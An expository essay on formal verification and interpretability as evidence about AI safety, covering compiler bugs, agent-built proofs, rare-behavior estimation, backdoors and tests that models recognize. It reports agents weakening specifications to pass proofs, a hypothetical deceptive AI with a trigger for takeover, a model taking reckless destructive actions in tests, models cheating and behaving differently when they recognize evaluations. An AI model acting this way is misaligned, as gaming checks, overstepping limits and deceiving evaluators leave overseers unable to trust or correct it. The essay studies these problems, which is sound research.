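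Researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 new bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found mistranslations in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but none of the middle-stage bugs that it found in every other compiler. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. This passage later appeared on the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the critics from 1979, in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

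Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so its failure to find bugs in CompCert's proved parts is weak evidence about how they handle these features. Still, the proved and unproved parts belong to the same project, so careful programming alone doesn't easily explain why Csmith found bugs only in the unproved parts.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs, many of them serious, with effects such as crashed servers and wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes them as locating the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer",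 the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems*, which discuss the paper, give an example of a flawed specification that leaves open whether the system carries out a request at most once. If the network delivers a payment request twice, a server could pay twice and still meet this specification.

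The same pattern has appeared in software that AI agents wrote and proved. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression program, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any data under a gigabyte. A program that copied files without compressing them would also satisfy this theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how Claude tried to break lean-zip with 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

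### An operating system proved by AI agents

Language models have made proofs about code much easier to produce. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, but several language models can now prove detailed properties of decompression code in about 20 minutes.

In the most ambitious example so far, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, less than $3,000 in subscriptions and some rented servers, and produced about 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq.

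One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. It covers eight processor cores interrupting one another in any order and a power failure at any moment, which no set of tests could cover. It also applies to the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. One shows how tests can miss an error however many are run. The kernel never switched on a processor setting it needed. Its developers had tested it only on an emulator, where the setting is on by default, but the official processor specification has it off.

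The theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require any output. A computer that never output anything would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfies the bad sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggested testing for this by starting the system and typing the command.

They came closer to missing a problem with crash safety. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent whether all the work was finished, and it replied that the crash-safety theorem was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted after every crash with a new disk, rather than with the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had written this down in the project's notes, but the notes were long and the researchers hadn't read them in full. Rocq had accepted the proof because the proof itself was valid.

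Agents also sometimes weakened a function's specification to make it easier to prove. Rocq usually catches this later, when the proofs of different functions don't fit together, but it can't catch a mistake in the final theorem. The exact meaning of that theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' definitions and another 21,212 lines that describe the processor. Those lines are a tiny fraction of the proof but about four times as long as the kernel.

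Fetzer's gap between programs and machines appears here too. The researchers compared their description of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies in 77 tests. Many were harmless, but in one case their model always handled disk requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. They had to correct the model and repair the proof.

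Such repairs now take little time, which weakens the old complaint that every change to a program requires a new proof. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of proof work, but when xv6 changed, an agent typically updated the proofs in 35 minutes.

### From code to weights

In a proof about a network, the weights take the place of the code. Donaldson notes that running a transformer has an unusually clean specification for a large software system, because the next-token calculation is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. Donaldson's Keystone project aims to prove that the software serving language models computes this function correctly. Such a proof would not rule out mistakes in the weights, which correct software would reproduce.

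Whether the function itself is any good is a separate question, and most networks have no specification to check it against. Gross and colleagues could prove an accuracy bound because their specification, "output the largest number," was exact and fixed before training. For a network that recognizes photographs of cats, developers have labeled examples instead of a rule, and they have neither for a model's goals.

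Trained weights also aren't divided into readable units. The xv6 proof has a separate specification for each function, and programmers had already chosen and named those functions. Even so, the agents got stuck on the file system while describing everything as raw disk contents, and they finished only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories. Those concepts were available because people had designed the kernel around them. In a trained network, researchers have to discover the concepts, and there may not be any that fit exactly.

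A network can, however, be easier to re-verify after a change than ordinary software. Gross and colleagues' verifier works for any weights in the same architecture, so it only has to be rerun after retraining.

Even a valid bound applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round. Near 100 million, standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Chips and software libraries add long sums in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different logits on different machines. When the top two logits are nearly tied, this can change which one is highest.

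Rounding has undermined mathematical guarantees before. Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person, and a presentation from Lean (2026) cites an attack that broke this guarantee by exploiting floating-point arithmetic. For a network, the natural remedy is to put an upper limit on the total rounding error and certify an answer only if its lead exceeds that limit. This would lower the bounds, and in a deep network the worst-case allowance for rounding could grow as quickly as the other worst-case errors did.

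A deployed language model also includes software that splits text into tokens, picks each output token, often at random, and passes some outputs to other programs. A theorem about logits doesn't cover that software. Researchers could extend the theorem step by step, as the xv6 proof extends down to individual machine instructions, but it would still assume that the hardware works as described. A faulty chip that occasionally multiplies incorrectly could change the model's answers without changing its weights.

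## Rare behavior in the part an account leaves unexplained

A proof about a program covers every input in its specification. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so researchers often test an account of how one works by running the account in place of the model and measuring how much the average loss on text rises. The average hardly changes if the account misses something the model does once in a million tokens, but a safety auditor may be looking for just that kind of rare behavior.

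### One token in a million

Suppose an account reproduces a model perfectly except on one token in a million, where its loss is 10 nats higher. (The nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) That is an enormous error, because the account gives the correct token about *e*<sup>10</sup>, or 22,000, times less probability than the model does. But the effect on the average loss is only

$$10\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.00001$$

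*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the best whole-model weight decomposition so far. Running the model without the decomposition's leftover component raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.72. This 0.01 gap is a thousand times as large as the effect of the rare behavior. Both losses are rounded, so the true gap could be anything up to 0.02. When the model runs with only the parts that matter on each token, the gap is 0.23, which could include the effects of 23,000 such behaviors.

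Percentages make the gap look even smaller. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens gives a loss of 10.83. The original model improves on this by 8.12 and the decomposed one by 8.11, so one could say the parts explain 99.9% of the model's performance. *Dmitry's Koan*, a forum post, points out that one can "explain" almost all the loss of an 80-billion-weight model by counting which runs of three or four tokens are common, though few people would accept those counts as an explanation of the model.

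Other figures for the decomposition also miss rare events. A part counts as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a part that is essential on only one token in two million would not be among the 9,972 parts counted. The test with adversarial masks used 128 texts of 512 tokens each. Those 65,536 tokens have about a 6% chance of including a given event that occurs once per million tokens.

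### Missing performance, weights and inputs

An account can leave out some of a network's performance, some of its weights, or some of the inputs it might receive. These omissions differ, as the absolute-value network with the extra third unit shows. An account of that network might describe only the first two units, and researchers might have checked it on numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

| What the account leaves out | Absolute-value network with a third unit | Decomposed language model |
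|---|---|---|
| Performance | Nothing on the inputs checked | 0.01 of loss without the leftover component |
| Weights | The third unit | The leftover component, and the embedding and unembedding |
| Inputs | Everything outside the range checked | Text unlike the training data |

The account of the small network already scores perfectly on the inputs checked, so no improvement in that score could reveal what the account leaves out.

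Giving every weight a role would not be enough either. ARC rejects checking a model one neuron at a time because deception would lie in how the neurons interact, not in any single neuron. It wants to break a model into "pieces that can't conspire against you", which requires knowing how the pieces work together as well as what each one does.

### What the unexplained part could contain

If nobody has explained some of a model's weights, we can't rule out that those weights do something harmful, but this doesn't show how likely the harm is. People disagree about how much a good partial account should reassure us.

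The forum post *vojtakovarik's shortform* describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that acts as a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The explanation "It is behaving as a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of the loss on ordinary inputs, but using the AI would still be fatal.

After some replies, vojtakovarik narrowed the claim to say that the score is good for tracking progress in interpretability but can't provide a guarantee. A commenter agreed, but argued that it would be much harder to explain how the AI works, rather than only its outputs, without noticing the problem. A deceptive AI would probably reason about whether to deceive on a fairly large share of inputs, so an understandable account of 99.9% of the loss, with its internal steps checked too, would probably have to include that reasoning. The commenter conceded that the crucial mechanism might be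 in the other 0.1%, or that someone might have inserted a backdoor.

Whether researchers would see the machinery behind a rare behavior depends on how they look for it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks every input for signs of the current year and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. The check always runs, but deleting it changes no output before then, so a method that rates parts by their effect on the output would rate it as unimportant.

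The decomposition paper also measures how strongly a part reacts to its input, whether or not the reaction affects the output. By this measure, the year check could be active on almost every text. But the researchers expect many harmless parts to react without affecting the output, so this alone would not make the check stand out.

Another reply is that the unexplained part may be mostly noise. The best evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders, so it concerns activations rather than weights. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the autoencoder's error from the original activations. Independent noise could not be predicted this way. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, so some of it may be error that the autoencoder introduced.

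Autoencoders are also most likely to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. One common type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

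Real models probably contain many rare features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah notes that an autoencoder with 13 million features had found features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there. He estimates that at least a hundred times as many features are left to find, and thinks the rarest may be impossible to find without much more efficient methods. Knowledge of coffee shops is harmless, but an auditor who can't identify the remaining features can't tell whether any of them are harmful.

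Researchers who can prove a worst-case bound, as Gross and colleagues did for their small network, don't need to know what the unexplained part contains. In deeper networks, the allowances for error compound until such bounds are useless.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Even without a bound, one might estimate how often a model does something rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. It requires an input distribution and a precise definition of the behavior. Wu and Hilton were both at ARC, whose long-term plan relies on such estimates.

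They used transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random Spanish words or hexadecimal characters, and the behavior was that a particular token got the highest logit. For each of eight input distributions, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. They had measured these probabilities with 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) runs, which produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the measured values for the rarest tokens are rough.

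Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. A random sample would have to be about 15,000 times as large to contain, on average, one occurrence of the rarest targets.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the behavior more common, then corrects for the change. If *p* is the original distribution and *q* the new one, then

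$$P_p(\text{behavior})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{behavior on }x]\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a behavior occurs only when a certain word, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, appears in both of two positions. Its probability is 10<sup>−8</sup>. If we instead draw the word half the time in each position, the behavior occurs in a quarter of the samples. Each of these has a weight of (0.0001/0.5)<sup>2</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, and a quarter of that is 10<sup>−8</sup>.

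Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose the new distribution. One version adjusted each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens. Both versions had to find inputs that trigger the behavior.

The third method, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate a behavior's probability without an input that triggers it. It runs the model on random inputs, splits each final activation into two uncorrelated pieces, and combines every first piece with every second piece. Suppose the behavior occurs only when both pieces are large enough, and that 10 of 10,000 samples have a large enough first piece and a different 10 have a large enough second piece. No sample produces the behavior, but 10 × 10 = 100 of the 100 million combinations do, so the estimate is one in a million. This calculation treats the two pieces as independent,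 which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than random sampling. A fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution to differences between logits, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Results varied a lot between input distributions. The random walk was the best method on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

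But the scoring relied on probabilities that nobody would know in practice. Many estimates were zero, and the scoring formula is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoided this adjustment by using a formula that gives zero estimates a large but finite penalty. They found that the methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

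They also proposed a method that searches among activations in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats. If one activation in ten gets through each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. With roughly equal penalties for estimates that are too high and too low, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model.

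The ranking changed when the scoring penalized underestimates more than overestimates. Wu and Hilton's formula gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method under this formula because its estimates tend to be too high. An auditor looking for catastrophic behavior might prefer that bias, though it would also cause more false alarms.

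None of these methods reads an algorithm from the weights. Quadratic logit decomposition uses activations from actual runs, and only from the end of the network. Hilton hopes for methods that also use the intermediate layers. Such a method might reveal that a catastrophe would follow if three particular neurons were active together, and estimate how often they are, even if nobody could find an input that activates all three.

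ARC's later algorithm for networks with random weights uses only the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested it on rare outputs against sampling that used a similar number of operations, enough for 5,695 runs of a network with four hidden layers. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times too small for that many runs to measure. It remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small.

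For larger trained models, recent progress has been in more efficient testing. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated how often a 4-billion-weight model behaves harmfully by mixing its logits with those of a less safe version. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, and can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Both methods test for known kinds of harm, and they help only if the unsafe version produces those harms more often.

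Another approach extrapolates from the worst results in a test set to predict failures in wider use. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake. But it can predict too few if the test set misses a rare type of input on which the model fails often.

### A limit from cryptography

Some networks may be impossible to interpret from their finished weights by any practical method. Under widely held assumptions, one can obfuscate, or scramble the code of, any two programs of equal size and identical behavior so that no efficient method can tell which scrambled version came from which. ARC gives a stronger description, that the scrambled code reveals nothing beyond inputs and outputs. This is true of some programs, including some neural networks, under cryptographic assumptions,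 but it is not true of programs in general.

This limit applies to networks deliberately built to resist inspection, and is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks. It also depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. A fast enough algorithm for those problems would remove the limit.

Estimating a probability can still be easier than finding a trigger. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Wu and Hilton point out that finding an input that gives a particular string is infeasible, but one can estimate how often that string occurs by treating the outputs as random. This works only if the outputs have no special pattern, and a hidden trigger is such a pattern. Hilton therefore expects that an estimator may need advice about where a backdoor is.

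ARC hopes to get this advice by watching training, since someone who saw a program before it was scrambled doesn't have to unscramble it. This requires access to the whole process that produced the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues think that estimates for trained networks will probably require a record of training, and that estimates for maliciously chosen weights will require a record of how someone chose them. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model has neither record, and a developer who starts from another company's published weights would lack the earlier part of the training record.

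## From an algorithm to a goal: what the weights leave open

An auditor who had watched a model's whole training and could work out every operation it performs would still need more to support a claim such as "This model wants power," because power is something in the world and weights are numbers that multiply other numbers. Researchers disagree about what else the auditor would need, and in particular about whether someone has to observe the model's behavior.

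### Why weights alone do not fix a goal

The argument goes like this:

1. A network's weights and architecture determine what operations it performs on lists of numbers.
2. A goal concerns things in the world, such as cheese, money or somebody's safety.
3. The numbers stand for things in the world because of how the inputs come about and what happens to the outputs.
4. Therefore, the weights alone do not determine what the network's goal is.

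A controller that outputs ReLU(20 − *x*) warms a room colder than 20 degrees if *x* comes from a thermometer and the output sets a heater. With the same weights, it tops up a tank that holds less than 20 liters if *x* comes from a gauge and the output runs a pump.

In modular addition, even the complete structure of the task leaves the labels open. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 = 1. Now multiply every label by 3 and keep the remainder after division by 7:

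| Old label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The same sum now reads 2 + 1 = 3, which is also correct. Every other sum is correct too, because 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*).

An analyst who had the network but not the designer's list of tokens could identify 0, since adding it changes nothing. Any of the other six elements could be "one", and the waves that Nanda and colleagues found don't help identify which. A network that places the numbers around a circle in their usual order has frequency 1, but the same weights have frequency 2 under the new labels. Different random seeds lead to different frequencies, so neither labeling looks more natural. If such a network steered a dial with seven positions to "one", the analyst could tell from the weights that it always steers to the same position, but not what is written there.

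Addition modulo 7 is unusually symmetrical, though. Suppose a network contained a table of the distances between fifty cities. Almost any reassignment of the names would get some distances wrong, so someone with a map could probably name every city without seeing an example. Williams and colleagues mention theories of content that rely on this kind of match between internal states and something outside. A large language model has far more structure than a distance table, so its weights may leave much less open than the adder's do. But the person naming the cities would still need a map, which isn't in the weights, and would have to guess that the numbers were distances and not ticket prices.

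The goal we attribute to a network can also depend on facts about its environment that its weights don't record. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If we read this mouse's weights perfectly, we would find a search for something yellow. We could call it a search for cheese only after learning what is yellow in the mouse's world.

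The purpose of an operation can depend on outside facts too. Williams and colleagues describe three circuits that researchers might find in a model. One detects a regulator's checks and hides the model's ability to write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three suppress information that the model has, so researchers who identified only the suppression would treat them alike.

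### Learning about the inputs without testing the model

We can learn what a network's inputs denote without running the network. We find out that *x* is a temperature by following the wire to the thermometer, and which token is "cat" by looking it up in the tokenizer's list. We need such outside facts to give the parts of an account their meaning, but that doesn't show that we need behavioral tests to validate the account's claims about goals.

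ARC draws the line in a similar place. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so ARC would sample real inputs to find out. It would still refuse to generalize from samples of the model's own behavior. The reason for the double standard is that training has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the world that way. (The exception is data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples.)

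Suppose a network misbehaves whenever its input exceeds 4, and we have read this threshold from the weights. The inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, but we don't know the mean. The network then misbehaves on about one input in 32,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 97% chance of containing no such case, so a tester would probably estimate the rate at zero. But the same 1,000 inputs typically give the mean to within about 0.03, and we can use that estimate and the threshold to calculate the rate to within about 13%.

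The calculation depends on the inputs being normally distributed. If extreme inputs are more common than that, the estimate will be too low, and 1,000 samples probably won't reveal the mistake. So rare inputs can make this approach fail, much as rare behaviors make testing fail. ARC accepts that it needs some prior assumption about the inputs, but it has spent very little time working on the problem concretely.

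Williams and colleagues argue that knowing the inputs isn't enough. They hold that internal structure explains something only once researchers have validated its function by observing its effects on the system's outputs. I think researchers need to know those effects but don't have to observe them. Gross and colleagues established a fact about one part's effect on the output without running their network. They deduced from the weights that no value the part could take on certain inputs would change the network's answer.

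### What a theorem about a goal would need

Proving that a model has goal *G* in the way Gross and colleagues proved accuracy would require a function *f* that scores how well the model's outputs fit the goal, and an input distribution *D* that covers the situations the claim is about. Nobody has written down either for a frontier model. ARC describes the distribution it cares about most only informally, as something like "plausible inputs for GPT-6".

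The nearest thing to an *f* is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard examine in detail. Under this definition, a decision is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it is optimal for that goal. For a simple version, suppose a mouse passes ten forks in a maze and turns toward the cheese at nine of them. If we give each turn toward the cheese a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a log-probability of −3.25, compared with −6.93 for coin flips. The difference, 3.68, can serve as the score. The score would be 0 for a mouse that turned toward the cheese half the time and 6.93 for one that always did. The weights of an artificial mouse determine the probability of every turn, so in principle we could calculate this score without running the network.

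Rajcic and Søgaard show two problems with such a definition. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for obtaining cheese, so the definition cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation required by known solution methods grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This second problem is relevant to frontier models because they constantly interact with people and other AI systems.

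An agent may also pursue a goal badly because it lacks the ability. One proposed way to account for this is to measure the agent's abilities first, then compare its behavior with the best that an agent with those abilities could do.

Telling a goal from a more specific version of it is even harder. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it within an hour. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the behavior seen so far often fits both versions. The added condition may be the part that matters to an auditor, such as when the two possible goals are "help the user" and "help the user unless nobody is watching".

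Here the weights have an advantage over tests. If two goals lead to different actions on some possible input, a network that acts on one of them must contain something that causes the difference, as the third unit did in the doctored absolute-value network. Outputs can't distinguish goals that lead to the same actions on every possible input, but in that case which one the model has doesn't affect what it does until somebody retrains it.

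But most possible inputs to a language model are gibberish, and the model might do anything on those, so hardly any goal fits its behavior on every possible input. Someone has to decide which inputs count, which means supplying the missing *D*.

ARC's plan also needs a scoring function that rates how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are. The function must be mathematically well defined, but it may be far too slow to use in practice. One ARC researcher considers the scoring function the most neglected part of the agenda. The current ideas either leave hard questions to the user's future self or have the model guess what an idealized future self would want. In both cases, the function has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. A score based on camera images, for instance, would be just as high if the model had tampered with the cameras.

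However, ARC does not need a definition of "goal", because it wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, whatever the model is trying to do. This may well be the better question for safety, although answering it still requires a definition of catastrophe and a description of the situations the model will meet.

### Two arguments against looking for goals inside

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because one can measure only how well a particular formal model fits a system. They add that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights, did no better than chance.

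Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment shows that the classifier failed to find a pattern in raw weights, and they allow that the classifier may be to blame. This result is much weaker than their conclusion that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in the weights. A linear network's matrices multiply out to a single matrix, which (with any constants) determines how the network sorts its inputs. An analyst could tell the two tasks apart by comparing these matrices, unless the matrices are the same, in which case the two "goals" produced the same behavior.

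Their evidence from biology is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find an explicit goal inside a system. One study found brain activity in mice that tracked their progress through a task, whatever the task was. The mice could apparently reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If AI systems work like this, researchers could search a system that reliably pursues a goal and find no part that represents it. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch many agents interact in realistic simulations. They accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings, and that simulations may become outdated as people use AI in new ways.

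In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current internal methods can't rule out alternatives to the view that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They don't deny that models could have them. For example, researchers often look for beliefs by training a probe to tell true sentences from false ones based on a model's activations. The probe might instead have learned to detect sentences that experts widely believe, which are mostly the same sentences.

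A model might also accept a statement without believing it, as a defense lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. Telling the two apart requires varying the evidence and the stakes and seeing what changes. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are far too coarse for this.

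Intentions raise a similar problem. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may represent one word as the line's ending while another candidate also influences the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to the first word as a human intention would require. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup in mind when they plan. The two internal representations alone can't show which description is better.

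They borrow two examples from a neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. The first is that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. The second is about weakly electric fish. Researchers used to apply electrical signals to the whole fish, and they learned that prey produces much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt. Applying those narrower signals led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

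The fish example gives a good reason to use behavior to discover what to look for, but the difference between belief and acceptance concerns what the claim means. Saying that a model believes something is partly saying how it would act if the stakes changed, so the claim is about behavior in many contexts. The weights determine what the model would do in each of those contexts, so an analyst who could deduce that behavior from the weights wouldn't need to observe it in experiments.

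No one can deduce it for a large language model, so for now Friedman and Duede are right in practice. They call internal methods inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily", and they think work on mechanisms is worth pursuing as part of the explanation. But they also concede that behavior in one context may not carry over to another. They regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue, but it leaves an auditor with the original problem with testing.

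### Convincing other people

Sound evidence can still fail to persuade a company to act. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt imagines a tool that reads a model's internal states and reports that an action the model proposed would have terrible consequences, which the model probably intends, but humans can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that such a report would get a company to take expensive steps such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. He thinks the evidence must rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand.

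This is a prediction about people, and Greenblatt sees several uses for internal evidence that don't depend on convincing everyone:

- It could lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. (They would have to avoid searching too hard, because with enough effort one might make any model look bad.)
- If someone has already caught a model sabotaging research, internal evidence could help to show whether it did so because of dangerous aims.
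- Researchers could use a detector to test ways of preventing misalignment, and those who trust it could take more precautions.
- A company could commit in advance to act on a detector's result, perhaps in a legally binding contract.

Others replied that people distrust internal evidence because today's tools are unreliable, and that this could change. Doctors act on abnormal brain recordings in patients without outward symptoms because such recordings have predicted illness before. People might come to trust a detector in the same way if it had repeatedly matched misbehavior they could see, although that trust would rest on behavioral evidence. Greenblatt similarly thinks internal evidence could be enough if researchers could read a model's malign reasoning and that reasoning predicted its actions well.

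Amodei has argued nearly the opposite, that it is hard to rally support for dealing with deceptive AI partly because nobody can yet catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The two views are compatible if people who look inside a model then find an action they can show to everyone else.

ARC's defense of ambitious work on weights is strongest in Greenblatt's difficult case, where people can't understand the harm. Suppose a model has learned that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows about the second effect. If the model suggested using the chemical, a tester would see a helpful suggestion. ARC hopes to record each fact as the model learns it during training and give it to the estimator too, so that the estimated risk of catastrophe would include the damage to the ozone layer. People might not believe the estimate, but developers could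 still train the model to lower it without persuading the public.

### Tests that models recognize

ARC hasn't fully explained even a network with 432 weights, but developers must decide whether to release vastly larger models. They rely on behavioral tests, supplemented by what they can learn from activations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, also considers how people use the model, its relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of the training process.

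Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, used behavioral tests and internal evidence together. In tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which made an innocent mistake less plausible. Greenblatt expects internal evidence to support behavioral evidence in this way. The internal evidence here came from activations during particular runs, not from an algorithm read from the weights.

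*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for unintended goals. The institute places a model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and watches whether it sabotages safety research. In later tests by the institute, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged the research. The institute called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

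Passing a test is much weaker evidence of good goals if a model with bad goals can recognize the test and behave well for it. Suppose a model with good goals always passes, and a model with bad goals passes only 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the goals are good by five. Now suppose the model with bad goals recognizes the test 96% of the time and always passes when it does, but still passes only 20% of the time when it doesn't. It passes 96.8% of the time overall, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

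The 96% figure is plausible. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems in use are weakening. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, so the weakening also affects oversight after release.

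But a model that identifies a situation as a likely test doesn't necessarily act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

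*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that allowed cheating, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. They may also agree with Hsu and Arnesen's results better than they first appear to, since the sentence hints at what the benchmark measures as well as revealing that the task is part of a benchmark.

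Anthropic also looks for test awareness inside its models, because they don't always mention it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rates the internal evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means awareness of the test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received such a rating, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

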